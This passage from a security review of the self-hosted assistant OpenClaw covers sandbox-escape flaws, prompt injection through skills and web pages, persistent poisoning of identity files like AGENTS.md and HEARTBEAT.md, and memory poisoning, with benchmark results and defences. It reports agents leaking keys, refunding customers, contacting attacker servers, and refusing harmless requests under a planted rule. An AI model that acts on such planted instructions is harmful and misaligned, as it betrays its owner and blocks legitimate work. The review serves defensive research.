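Two of the Claw Chain flaws allowed this in OpenShell, one of several sandboxes that OpenClaw supports. OpenClaw checked that a file's path was inside the sandbox before using the file, but an attacker could replace the path with a link to somewhere else between the check and the operation. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. CVE-2026-44112 allowed writing outside the sandbox, and OSV's *CVE-2026-44113* (2026) describes the equivalent for reading. According to Cyera's *Claw Chain*, the writing flaw could let an attacker alter the configuration, plant a backdoor and keep control of the host.

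The fourth flaw, CVE-2026-44115, involved a similar gap but did not involve an escape. After OpenClaw validated a command, the shell (the program that carries out typed commands) filled in stored values that had not been visible during validation. A command that looked harmless could therefore return access keys. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Could Enable Full AI Agent Takeover* and Cyera both rate the flaw 8.8 out of 10 on the standard CVSS severity scale.

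Assessors disagree much more about the write flaw. OpenClaw's own advisory, listed by OSV as *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), scores it 5.3 under CVSS version 3 and 6.0 under version 4, both medium. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it 9.6 (critical) and 8.4 (high) in *CVE-2026-44112* (2026). OpenClaw's developers assume that the attack is hard to carry out and alters data without exposing any. The first assumption is reasonable because the attack depends on timing, but the second is too narrow for an assistant, since someone who can write to openclaw.json can change who may do what. An operator who relied on OpenShell should have treated the flaw as high severity.

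The next table gives scores, where available, from the developers' advisories or the vulnerability records. It mixes two versions of CVSS, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Flaw | What it allowed | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 | Stealing the gateway token with one click | 8.8, high | 2026.1.29 |
| CVE-2026-28473 | Approving commands without the approval scope | 8.1, high | 2026.2.2 |
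| CVE-2026-44112 | Writing outside the OpenShell sandbox | 5.3 to 9.6, disputed | 2026.4.22 |
| CVE-2026-44113 | Reading outside the OpenShell sandbox | 8.3, high | 2026.4.22 |
| CVE-2026-44115 | Revealing keys through approved-looking commands | 8.8, high (Cyera) | 2026.4.22 |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Posing as the owner from a local program | 8.5, high | 2026.4.22 |
| GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr | Changing protected settings through a manipulated model | High | 2026.4.23 |
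| GHSA-8v95-qqcm-qp9h | Skipping role checks when pairing devices | 8.7, high (NixOS) | 2026.5.27 |
| GHSA-8f46-3xx3-8c9m | Exceeding approved permissions on a node | 7.7, high | 2026.6.5 |

Severity scores are a rough guide at best. The NixOS tracker has two entries about allowlists in chat integrations. In one, scored 7.7, senders outside the allowlist could perform unauthorised operations, and in the other, scored 2.3, callers could run commands outside the allowlist. An operator who uses an affected integration should read the description before trusting the score.

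### A confused deputy with no software flaw

Sometimes an attacker can get admin access just by asking the assistant for it. In MITRE's case AML.CS0048, from January 2026, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher read credentials for connected services from the configuration file, then prompted the assistant through its chat window and used its skills to get root access, meaning full administrative control, inside its container. MITRE doesn't mention a broken access check, and the researcher wouldn't have needed to break one if the operators had left the interface open.

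Case AML.CS0049, a day later, concerns a demonstration skill with a hidden malicious prompt. When the assistant ran the skill, the prompt led it to execute the researchers' code on the user's system. MITRE observes that such a skill does not need to break the system, because it can instruct the system to act against itself. The researchers also exploited marketplace weaknesses to make the skill look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, so download counts are poor evidence that a skill is safe.

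Neither case would necessarily get a CVE number. OpenClaw normally closes reports of prompt injection unless the attacker also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. That is a defensible way to sort bug reports, since no patch to the gateway can stop a model from treating false input as true. But as a result, vulnerability databases contain many faulty checks and sandbox escapes and very few cases in which the attacker only had to mislead the assistant. A threat model built only from advisories will therefore underrepresent these attacks.

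The number of gateways open to strangers is hard to establish. United Nations University (UNU) reports 135,000 exposed installations in early 2026, and eSecurity Planet reports up to 180,000 at the time of the Claw Chain disclosure. The figure of about 500,000 cited earlier is for late March, between those two dates, but is far higher than both, so the three figures cannot be read as a trend. The sources probably used different counting methods. Some exposed gateways may also still require a password, so each figure is an upper limit on the number that strangers could use freely.

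### What the Trail of Bits audit found

The security company Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw in September 2026, as part of a programme it runs with OpenAI. The programme pairs Trail of Bits engineers and current AI models with open-source maintainers. In its first week, the programme produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

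ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities: 2 high, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. AI tools assisted the search, and Trail of Bits staff reviewed the results. The fixes are in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support release for operators who prefer fewer changes. An installation last updated to 2026.6.5 has every fix in the table above but none of these.

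The recurring causes are more useful to a reviewer than the totals because they apply to any assistant of this design. One cause was that permissions sometimes failed to carry over from one step of a request to the next. For example, if a guest asks for a report and the assistant starts a helper agent to write it, the helper works with the assistant's full access unless the guest's limits also apply to it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, delegated work now inherits the sandbox requirement of the person who started it, even if that person's role later changes.

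Other findings arose because OpenClaw had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule written for one name could miss another. In other cases, OpenClaw checked one resource and then acted on a different one, much as in the Claw Chain file flaws. The auditors also raised the issue of long-running tasks. An assistant may work for hours on a request, and if the operator withdraws a permission during that time, the work already under way has to stop, which a check at login cannot ensure.

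The audit is good evidence of what kinds of mistakes to look for, but weaker evidence that few remain. Its 24 findings aren't comparable to the hundreds of advisories from earlier in the year, because the auditors had limited time and examined the program after months of repairs. OpenAI employs OpenClaw's creator and supports the project, but this gives no particular reason to doubt the findings, since the audit reported problems that required two releases to fix.

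### The argument over *Agents of Chaos*

*Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, reported takeovers of OpenClaw agents and attracted wide attention. Peter Steinberger responded in a post on the OpenClaw blog. By his account, twenty researchers attacked six agents for two weeks and "found ugly failures". He does not deny the failures, but objects that the researchers ran the agents with administrator rights, disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The paper has since added a short acknowledgement that guardrails were off.

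This objection is about half right. Ordinary users get broad shell access and no sandbox by default, but they don't get disabled guardrails or an agent in what Steinberger calls "sudo mode". An assessor can fairly discount any result that depended on the disabled guardrails, but not the rest.

Steinberger also says the program assumes one trusted person per agent, and calls shared tool access "the design, not a hidden auth bug". This is a persuasive answer to researchers who expected the program to keep hostile users apart. It is less reassuring for a sole owner, who still faces prompt injection from emails and web pages.

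The maintainers have also received many poor reports. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security advisories, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. The maintainers closed 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical, or 87%. Steinberger's examples of bad reports include "plugins execute code" and "if I already have the token I can do bad things".

More than half of the reports were invalid, so the raw total greatly exaggerates the number of flaws. But 535 published advisories in 111 days is nearly five a day, which is a lot for an operator to keep up with. The invalid reports were also judged under OpenClaw's own trust model, which excludes most prompt injection and any attack by one user of a shared gateway on another. Some of those 746 reports may therefore describe things that could happen to an owner, though the counts don't show how many.

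### Shared sessions and sandboxing in OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0, released on 31 August 2026 as version 2026.8.1, made sharing an advertised feature. Team members can join a running session, pick up where someone else left off and assign tasks to each other, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026). TechSpot reports that an administrator can grant read-only, suggest, draft or full-participation access.

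The trust model has widened only slightly to match. OpenClaw's older guide described a single-user personal assistant, although it accepted a company team sharing an agent for business. The current wording accepts any team whose members trust each other, and OpenClaw presents roles as a way to organise such a team. If an operator omits the `gateway.roles` setting, no role limits apply.

Roles are still useful. An operator might let colleagues write in each other's sessions, limit guests to viewing them, and require a sandbox for every session a guest starts. OpenClaw then gives each guest a separate sandbox and, if the sandbox fails to start, refuses to run the session rather than falling back to the host. However, guests with viewing rights can still read complete shared transcripts, including tool output, and anyone with `operator.write` can still use tools across the whole gateway. Some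 ways of running code, including external coding programs that bring their own tools, also bypass the required sandbox, so the operator has to exclude them separately.

OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about the sandbox's default setting, but TechSpot reports that version 2.0 leaves it off. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, also reports this and adds that the new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk. SiliconANGLE's account is more favourable and stresses least-privilege controls and explicit trust boundaries. The accounts are consistent, since version 2.0 has more controls than its predecessors but the operator must switch several of them on.

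### Defences that limit escalation

The most dependable defence is to give each trust boundary its own agent, gateway and operating-system account. A family whose members trust each other can share one set. A consultant who serves two competing clients needs a separate set for each, ideally on separate machines, because roles and session settings within one gateway were not designed to isolate clients from each other. OpenClaw has an experimental command, `openclaw fleet`, that gives each tenant a separate container with its own saved state, credentials and network.

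The account that runs a team's assistant should also have access to as little as possible. The older guide from OpenClaw advises against signing that account in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager. A manipulated assistant can misuse only the logins it can reach, so this advice helps against both a confused deputy and a faulty check, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

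Scripts and secondary devices should have their own paired identities with only the scopes they need, and the shared token should stay with the operator. On a gateway with roles, OpenClaw recommends a default role that permits nothing, so that an unexpected login gets no access until someone assigns it a role. A role can only reduce the access a connection already has, so a reviewer can treat it as an upper limit without tracing every grant beneath it.

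Developers are mostly responsible for checks at the time of use, but an operator can test them by starting a long, harmless task from a limited account, withdrawing the account's access, and seeing whether the task stops. According to its documentation, OpenClaw closes a person's active connections as soon as their role changes, and restoring a withdrawn permission does not revive the old work. The one documented exception is that when staff use OpenAI's Codex to run the agent without a model policy and with certain hooks unavailable, input that OpenClaw has already accepted and mixed with other work may still be processed after its sender loses access.

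Sandboxing limits the damage when the other checks fail. According to OpenClaw, the default Docker sandbox has no network access, cannot change its own system files and runs without administrator rights. These limits will break some tasks, such as fetching a web page from a script, so many owners will be tempted to loosen them. It is better to loosen them for an agent that handles only the owner's requests than for one that also reads incoming mail.

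Command approvals are worth turning on, but they are weaker than a sandbox. OpenClaw calls them guardrails for the operator's intent because it ties each approval to an exact request without identifying everything the command might load or run. An owner who approves a script therefore also approves whatever it does.

Running `openclaw security audit` after any change checks for exposed gateways, loose file permissions, permissive command approvals and sandbox settings that have no effect because the sandbox is off. The older guide lists open channels combined with active tools as the first thing to fix, ahead of public network exposure. The audit's `--fix` option makes only a small set of changes, mainly to group-chat policies, log redaction and file permissions. The operator still has to decide whether each caller on the reviewer's list should be there.

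## Protecting the files that define the assistant's identity

An attacker who cannot reach any admin function may still be able to add a sentence to one of the four identity files (SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, AGENTS.md and USER.md), and that sentence can affect every later request. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) groups the persona, behavioural rules, description of the owner and guidance on when to use each tool in an "instruction layer".

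### How a text file changes behaviour

A language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed between sessions, so the model carries nothing over by itself. OpenClaw therefore gives it the identity files again at the start of every session. If AGENTS.md requires the assistant to ask before sending documents to anyone new, and an attacker adds an exception for one address, the model may follow the amended rule as readily as the original. Switching to another model would not remove the exception, because the new model would read the same file.

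A change to an identity file may not take effect immediately. In Hermes Agent, according to Nous Research, an edit to SOUL.md during a session takes effect only after the owner restarts the session. This delay helps an attacker because the conversation where the edit happens can look normal. It also gives a defender time to compare the files with an approved copy before the next session loads them.

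Identity corruption doesn't change the assistant's credentials, so credential checks don't detect it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, notes that its identity checks establish who is calling but not what is running behind that identity. Similarly, *SoulAuth* (2026), an identity system for people and long-lived AI agents, can record that an agent kept its identity when it moved to new software, but it doesn't determine whether the agent's memory, rules or behaviour stayed the same.

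Tests for impersonation would also miss a corrupted SOUL.md. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) tests for impersonation with forged identity claims, but an assistant with a corrupted SOUL.md doesn't need to forge its identity.

### Planted instructions that lasted into later sessions

In February 2026 the AI security company HiddenLayer demonstrated an attack on the AI assistant OpenClaw (MITRE AML.CS0051). *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz et al., 2026) describes a user asking the assistant to summarise a malicious web page. Hidden text on the page led the model to run a script, which added instructions to a workspace file called HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw included this file in the system prompt of each new session and, by default, had the model carry out the tasks in it every 30 minutes. Following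 the added instructions, the model checked the researchers' server for further commands.

HEARTBEAT.md is not one of the four identity files, so a threat model limited to those four would not have included this attack. It is safer to protect every file that the program loads into the prompt as instructions.

Zenity's *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* reports a similar demonstration, in which researchers used indirect prompt injection to modify SOUL.md itself and used scheduled tasks to reinforce the change. This left the assistant listening for an attacker's instructions. The two demonstrations show that prompt injection can lead to lasting changes in these files, but not how often such attacks succeed.

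McCauley and colleagues relate the problem to a security principle called "write xor execute", which bars a program from modifying instructions while executing them. OpenClaw's workspace breaks this principle because the model can edit text that later serves as its own instructions. A strict ban on such edits would stop the assistant from updating these files as it learns about its owner, so McCauley and colleagues recommend a barrier that the assistant cannot bypass, combined with a way for the owner to approve changes.

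### What CIK-Bench measured

*Your Agent, Their Asset*, published in April 2026, has the most detailed measurements of attacks on identity files. Its test set, CIK-Bench, is named after the study's three categories: capability, identity and knowledge. Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini, connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the local file system, and sent it messages through Telegram. They checked the results outside the assistant, for example by confirming that an email had arrived. They controlled all the accounts, and Stripe was in test mode, so no money moved.

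In six of the study's 12 scenarios, the assistant leaks private data, such as access keys, a passport scan or medical notes. In the other six, it does something hard to undo, such as refunding customers, emailing a contract termination or deleting its own workspace. Each model faced 88 cases: 12 with no poisoning, 26 that targeted the identity files, 24 that targeted knowledge and 26 that used malicious skills. The results are averages over five runs.

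Each attack had two phases. In the injection phase, the researchers planted content in the assistant's files, either by messaging the assistant or by installing a skill. In the trigger phase, they made a request that led to the harmful action if the assistant relied on that content. The phases took place in separate sessions, except in 12 knowledge cases, where the researchers planted false context earlier in the same conversation.

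In one identity case, the researchers added a web address under their control to USER.md as the owner's backup location. The assistant had refused a request to back up the access keys before the change, but when a later message made the same request, it uploaded them to that address. According to Wang and colleagues, the assistant still recognised the keys as sensitive, but treated the destination as one the owner had authorised.

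The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the assistant acted without asking for confirmation. If it asked, they recorded a successful defence, even though a hurried owner might have agreed. The table gives the attack success rates, and its last two columns split the identity attacks by phase.

| Model | No poisoning | Capability | Knowledge | Identity | Accepted the identity change | Acted on it once in place |
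|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 65.4% | 60.8% |
| Average | 24.6% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 64.3% | 84.1% | 80.4% |

To measure the trigger phase separately, the researchers put the planted text directly into the identity files. GPT-5.4 accepted almost every identity change but acted on about three quarters of them. Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the changes. Wang and colleagues report that models differed most over AGENTS.md, which contains the behavioural rules. Opus 4.6 still acted on 60.8% of the changes once they were in place, so its refusals would give less protection if a malicious skill's script edited the files directly.

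Models resisted changes to memory less often. They accepted 87.5% to 100% of the knowledge injections and then acted on 60.0% to 89.2%. For malicious skills, the injection phase always succeeded because installing the skill was the injection.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the assistant's design and not in any particular model. Their conclusion is convincing for skills that contain scripts. Opus 4.6, the most resistant model overall, ran the harmful script in every such case because it didn't inspect the code. The choice of model mattered much more for written instructions. Opus 4.6 followed 3.3% of the malicious instructions in skill documentation, compared with 75.0% for Sonnet 4.5. Identity attacks also succeeded less than half as often against Opus 4.6 as against Sonnet 4.5. An operator can reduce the risk to the identity files by choosing a resistant model, but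 a third of the identity attacks still succeeded against the best one.

### Why written safety rules were not enough

The researchers then tested three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates under poisoning. The first added safety facts to MEMORY.md, such as the fact that refunds are irreversible. The second added rules to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside services. The third was a skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist for the assistant to complete before any action with real consequences.

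| Defence | Identity attacks | Knowledge attacks | Capability attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 87.7% |
| Safety facts in MEMORY.md | 36.2% | 35.8% | 76.9% | 49.6% |
| Safety rules in AGENTS.md | 49.2% | 55.0% | 75.4% | 59.9% |
| Checklist skill, installed only | 76.2% | 71.7% | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Checklist skill, loaded each session | 9.2% | 17.5% | 63.8% | 30.2% |

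With safety rules in the identity files, about 60% of attacks still succeeded on average. Even against identity attacks, the rules were less effective than a list of facts in memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that planted text can easily override safety advice alongside it in the context. The checklist did better, probably because it made the assistant trace each action to a clear instruction from the owner. But it worked well only when the researchers loaded it at the start of every session. When they only installed it, the assistant did not open it on its own.

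These results are a reason for caution about *ClawKeeper* (2026), a set of security tools for OpenClaw that, among other measures, writes safety rules into AGENTS.md. In its demonstration, the assistant revealed a password before the rules were added and withheld it afterwards. This is a useful improvement against careless requests, but the demonstration doesn't cover an attacker who has already changed AGENTS.md.

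Wang and colleagues also tried protecting the files themselves by requiring the assistant to show the owner any change that could affect later sessions and wait for approval before writing it. Averaged over the four models, the success rate of malicious writes fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. The rate for legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details, also fell, from 100% to about 6%. The researchers conclude that models cannot reliably tell malicious changes from legitimate ones, and that protecting the files effectively stops the assistant from learning.

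The test does not fully support this conclusion. The rule required the assistant to hold back every such change until someone approved it, so a model that followed it perfectly would have written nothing before then. Many of the legitimate updates that never reached the files may have been waiting for a reply. The rule was also only text in AGENTS.md, and Sonnet 4.5 still made 16.8% of the malicious changes. A better reading is that the assistant should ask for approval, but something other than the model has to enforce this.

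### Limits of the study and newer tests

CIK-Bench cannot show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Security researchers experienced in attacking OpenClaw wrote all the cases by hand and tested one installation of one program. They tested identity, knowledge and capability attacks separately, although a real attacker could combine them. The 26 identity cases cover four files together, so the overall results don't show which file most needs protection. Newer models have since replaced all four models in the study.

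Another limit, which Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoRedClaw*, is that CIK-Bench planted its changes through the user's own channel. An assistant has little reason to refuse when its user asks it to edit a file, so the high acceptance rates partly reflect ordinary obedience. In the *AutoRedClaw* tests, malicious content could reach the assistant only through sources such as web pages, emails and files.

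Averaged over four models, 65.7% of attempts to plant content in OpenClaw's files or skills succeeded. In separate tests with the content already in place, it led to the harmful action 69.2% of the time. Each phase included 30 cases per file, which allows some comparison between files. Averaged over three models, SOUL.md was the easiest of OpenClaw's text files to change (71.1%), and the models followed planted instructions most often when they were in AGENTS.md (77.8%).

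The SOUL.md result is not a strong basis for ranking the files. AGENTS.md and USER.md each had a success rate of 65.6%, which differs from the SOUL.md rate by only five successes in 90 attempts. In ZeroClaw, a similar assistant with more emphasis on security, the same three models almost never changed SOUL.md. A designer should therefore protect all the identity files, and could reasonably give AGENTS.md extra attention because the models followed it so readily.

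*AutoRedClaw* kept only cases that had already worked in a trial run with DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenClaw, and only about a fifth of the generated injection cases qualified. Its overall rates, including the 65.7%, therefore measure the success of attacks already known to be workable. An average web page with hidden instructions would probably succeed less often. Three of the four models also appear in CIK-Bench, so the study adds a more realistic route of attack but little evidence about newer models.

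The security-focused versions resisted injection better but completed fewer legitimate tasks. SeClaw, a hardened variant of OpenClaw, let 13.0% of injection attempts succeed but completed only 52.8% of the legitimate tasks, while OpenClaw completed 78.5%. ZeroClaw seems a better compromise, with 26.3% of attempts succeeding and 72.2% of tasks completed, but its protection depended heavily on the model. The attack success rate was below 20% with the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 63.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

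*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu et al., 2026) found an even larger gap between models. Attacks on OpenClaw's saved memory and configuration succeeded 76.7% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 10.0% with Opus 4.6. With SeClaw, the rate fell to 30.0% for GPT-5.4 but rose to 31.7% for Opus 4.6. These tests did not examine the persona files separately, so they are only indirect evidence about identity corruption. They suggest that an operator should test a hardened assistant with the model that will run it, because the same protections can make attacks less successful with one model and more successful with another.

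None of these studies covers the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Those models may well resist planted text better, as Opus 4.6 did, but a designer has no measured rate to rely on and should assume that some attempts will succeed.

### Who may edit which file

By default, OpenClaw lets the assistant write to all of its identity files. Some need to change more often than others, so it makes sense to set permissions for each file separately. The following division is a reasonable starting point for a personal assistant.

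| File | Who should change it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | The owner | It contains the operating rules, and models readily follow text planted there |
| SOUL.md | The owner | Values and boundaries seldom need to change |
| IDENTITY.md | The assistant during its first run, then the owner | The name and style are usually settled after setup |
| USER.md | The assistant may propose changes, and the owner approves them | Preferences change often, but a planted address can look like a preference |
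| HEARTBEAT.md | The owner | OpenClaw can act on it when nobody is present |

This division would still allow most everyday learning. If the assistant learns that its owner prefers short emails, it can save this in its memory store, which has separate controls. It would need approval only for changes that affect its rules or its profile of the owner. For USER.md, the designer could allow harmless preferences without approval but require it for email addresses, web links and instructions that the assistant would carry out automatically. The protection rule in CIK-Bench singled out the same kinds of content.

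*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes the separation further. It keeps the owner's policy in a zone that cannot change and puts claims from outside sources in another zone, where those claims have no authority over the assistant's actions. The part of the assistant that reads outside content can record what it finds but cannot act on it. The experiments concern planted memories, but AGENTS.md would fit well in the owner's policy zone.

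The tools for editing identity files should also have narrow access. The *Security Audit* of Psycheros, another self-hosted project, found that five of its identity-editing tools accepted any file name, so a manipulated assistant could have reached files outside the intended folder. The developers rated the flaw critical and restricted the tools to simple file names. That protects other files on the machine, but the assistant can still put harmful text in a file it is allowed to edit.

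### Approving and checking changes

Owners should approve changes to these files outside the chat. In CIK-Bench, the malicious requests arrived through Telegram, which an owner might also use to approve a change, so anyone who could send the request could also have sent the approval. A separate screen that requires the owner's login avoids this problem, provided that the program itself checks the approval instead of letting the model decide whether the owner has agreed.

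OpenClaw's browser-based Control UI already lets the owner edit the workspace files and preview the draft, so it is a suitable place for approving changes. But by default, the assistant can change the same files with its own tools, so an approval screen will work only if operating-system permissions or a sandbox keep the assistant from writing to them directly. The approval request should show the exact text, since a summary written by a manipulated model could leave out the harmful line.

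A program can detect unapproved changes to a file by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the hash of the approved version. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tests this on an agent's system prompt. With no defence, attacks that altered the prompt failed only 27% of the time, when the model refused to follow it. Checking the hash before starting the model stopped every attack, as expected, because almost any edit changes the hash. The approved hash must also be stored where the assistant can't change it, which is harder. Otherwise, the assistant could edit the file and update the hash to match.

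Digital signatures solve part of this problem. The owner signs each approved version with a secret key, and the program loads only files with a valid signature. The owner has to keep the key where the assistant cannot use it, such as on a phone. Signatures suit AGENTS.md and SOUL.md better than USER.md, which can change several times a day, because an owner who has to sign that many small changes will probably stop reading them. If a check fails, the program could load the last approved version and alert the owner, so that an innocent edit doesn't leave the assistant unusable.

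OpenClaw's threat model lists integrity checks for its configuration as a medium-term recommendation, after sandboxing for skills and several other measures. Operators therefore can't assume that the program already checks the integrity of the identity files.

Versioned copies are easier to introduce because they don't interrupt the assistant. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, keeps the identity files in a writable folder but can take snapshots of them. According to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, one command can snapshot the workspaces of all the agents in an installation. Snapshots let the owner see when a file changed and restore an earlier version. They do not prevent the change, and a snapshot taken afterwards will include it. Niu and colleagues found that SeClaw's combination of memory auditing and snapshots reduced the success rate of attacks on memory by only about one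 percentage point.

Someone therefore has to read the differences between versions. Wang and colleagues consider identity attacks harder to detect than false memories because no outside record can confirm whether an owner trusts an address. An automated checker has this problem, but the owner usually knows where the backups go. A short list of added and removed lines, with the message or web page that led to each change, would let the owner quickly spot an unfamiliar destination. New contacts, recurring tasks and weaker confirmation rules deserve the closest attention.

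If the owner finds a line in an identity file that nobody can explain, restoring the file may not be enough. Zenity's demonstration used scheduled tasks to reinforce the change to SOUL.md, so the owner should check the assistant's scheduled tasks and any recently installed skills before restarting it.

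## Controlling what enters the assistant's memory

An owner can block the assistant from editing AGENTS.md and SOUL.md with little inconvenience, because those files rarely change. The memory store changes almost every day, and much of what belongs in it comes from emails, web pages and files that other people wrote. Having to approve every new memory would soon frustrate the owner, but CIK-Bench showed that an assistant that records freely is easy to mislead.

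A designer can place controls at five points: when a memory entry is proposed, when the assistant writes it, while it is stored on disk, when it is retrieved in a later conversation, and when the assistant acts on it. A poisoned entry usually does harm only if it gets through all five, so a lenient check at one point is tolerable when a later one is strict.

### Why a false entry outlasts the message that caused it

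An ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the model's context. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that memory poisoning needs just one successful write, because the program reloads the entry in later sessions. In their survey of OpenClaw's security, Wang and colleagues add that later conversations can inherit the poisoned content and amplify it, so deleting the original entry may not undo all of its effects.

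In *Taming OpenClaw* (March 2026), Deng, Zhang and colleagues put a made-up policy rule into OpenClaw's memory, and in later sessions the assistant refused harmless requests because of it. The case study gives no success rate, so it shows only that such an attack is possible.

OpenClaw's memory lacked trust levels and expiry dates, as MITRE noted, and this made the problem worse. Suppose MEMORY.md contains the line "The Thursday class now starts at six." The owner may have said so, or the assistant may have read it on the gym's website or in a stranger's email. A month later, the line looks the same in all three cases, and nothing prompts anyone to ask whether it is still true. Dash and colleagues found that agent memory in general has no robust record of where an entry came from, and typically no check between the decision to save something and the save itself. Both findings date from the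 first half of 2026, so an assessor should check whether the installed version has since added any of these features.

The delay also makes an attack harder to notice and trace. Microsoft's description of how it protects Copilot's memory includes a hypothetical case in which a shared document contains hidden instructions. Nothing happens when the assistant reads the document. Days later, an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, the assistant changes its memory, and the attacker starts receiving the user's schedule. By then the user has no reason to suspect the document.

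### What prompts the assistant to save something

Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes into memory:

1. Text in the conversation tells the assistant to remember something, and it saves what it was told.
2. A standing policy in the system prompt, such as saving anything important, leaves the model to judge what qualifies.
3. The program condenses a long conversation to free up space, a step called compaction, and part of the summary goes into memory.
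4. The assistant turns a completed task into a reusable skill. Hermes Agent does this, but the version of OpenClaw in the study did not.

Only the first route involves an explicit command that a filter could look for. On the other routes, the model selects what to keep, and it has trouble distinguishing between sources once their text is in one context. Compaction prompts usually don't include an instruction to leave out untrusted material.

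The researchers tested these routes with 3,240 cases in which hostile content sat in documents, emails, web pages or tool output. After each session, a second model judged whether the planted content had reached memory. The researchers then made a related request in a separate session to see whether the assistant relied on it. The last column for each assistant counts only cases where the write succeeded.

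| Type of attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: later relied on | Hermes: written | Hermes: later relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Instruction that depends on a routine reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim that survives compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
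| Made-up record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Made-up procedure saved as a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Both assistants ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from their design. Hermes saves memories more readily and puts them into the system prompt at the start of each session. An operator can lower the risk considerably by narrowing what the assistant may remember, but the assistant will then also forget more of what its owner wanted kept.

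The low OpenClaw figure may understate the risk. Dash and colleagues attribute it to OpenClaw retrieving memories only when the model searches for them. That is true of older daily logs, but MEMORY.md loads automatically in the owner's main private session, so a false entry there might have more influence than the average suggests. The test also labelled email, chat and web content as untrusted, which probably made the attacks less successful than they would be in ordinary use.

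Earlier research assumed an attacker with more access. AgentPoison (2024) required direct access to the memory store. MINJA needed only ordinary queries, but the attacker still had to be able to talk to the agent. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises both assumptions as impractical, and later attacks have instead used web pages and other content that an agent reads during its normal work.

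### Companies that plant recommendations

Some businesses already try to influence what assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. The links were typically behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prefilled request that also asked it to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, and some used ready-made tools sold for the purpose.

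These figures count attempts, and Microsoft reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time. It could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The links pointed to hosted assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot, so they are not evidence of attacks on OpenClaw. They do show that a threat model should include advertisers as well as criminals. An advertiser may want only a favourable mention the next time the owner asks which invoicing software to buy.

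The buttons put a pre-filled request in the box where the user types, so a system that uses simple source labels for memories would attribute the request to the user. An assistant that accepts pre-filled text should treat it as outside content until the owner has seen and confirmed it.

### Silent writes

The next point of control is when the assistant writes to memory. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an attacker could alter OpenClaw's long-term memory. In each of 40 cases, the attacker asked the assistant to change a marked item, and the researchers checked the file on disk. With no defence, the change succeeded 60.4% to 71.5% of the time, depending on the model. Placing markers around untrusted text reduced this to 26.0% to 31.2%, and fixed instructions against harmful actions reduced it to 17.3% to 20.4%.

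The attacker's request arrived as part of the user's own message, so these figures mainly apply to a bot that other people can write to. The models tested (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini) were also weak by current standards. The experiment is more useful for comparing the defences than for estimating today's risk. Even the better defence let through about one change in five.

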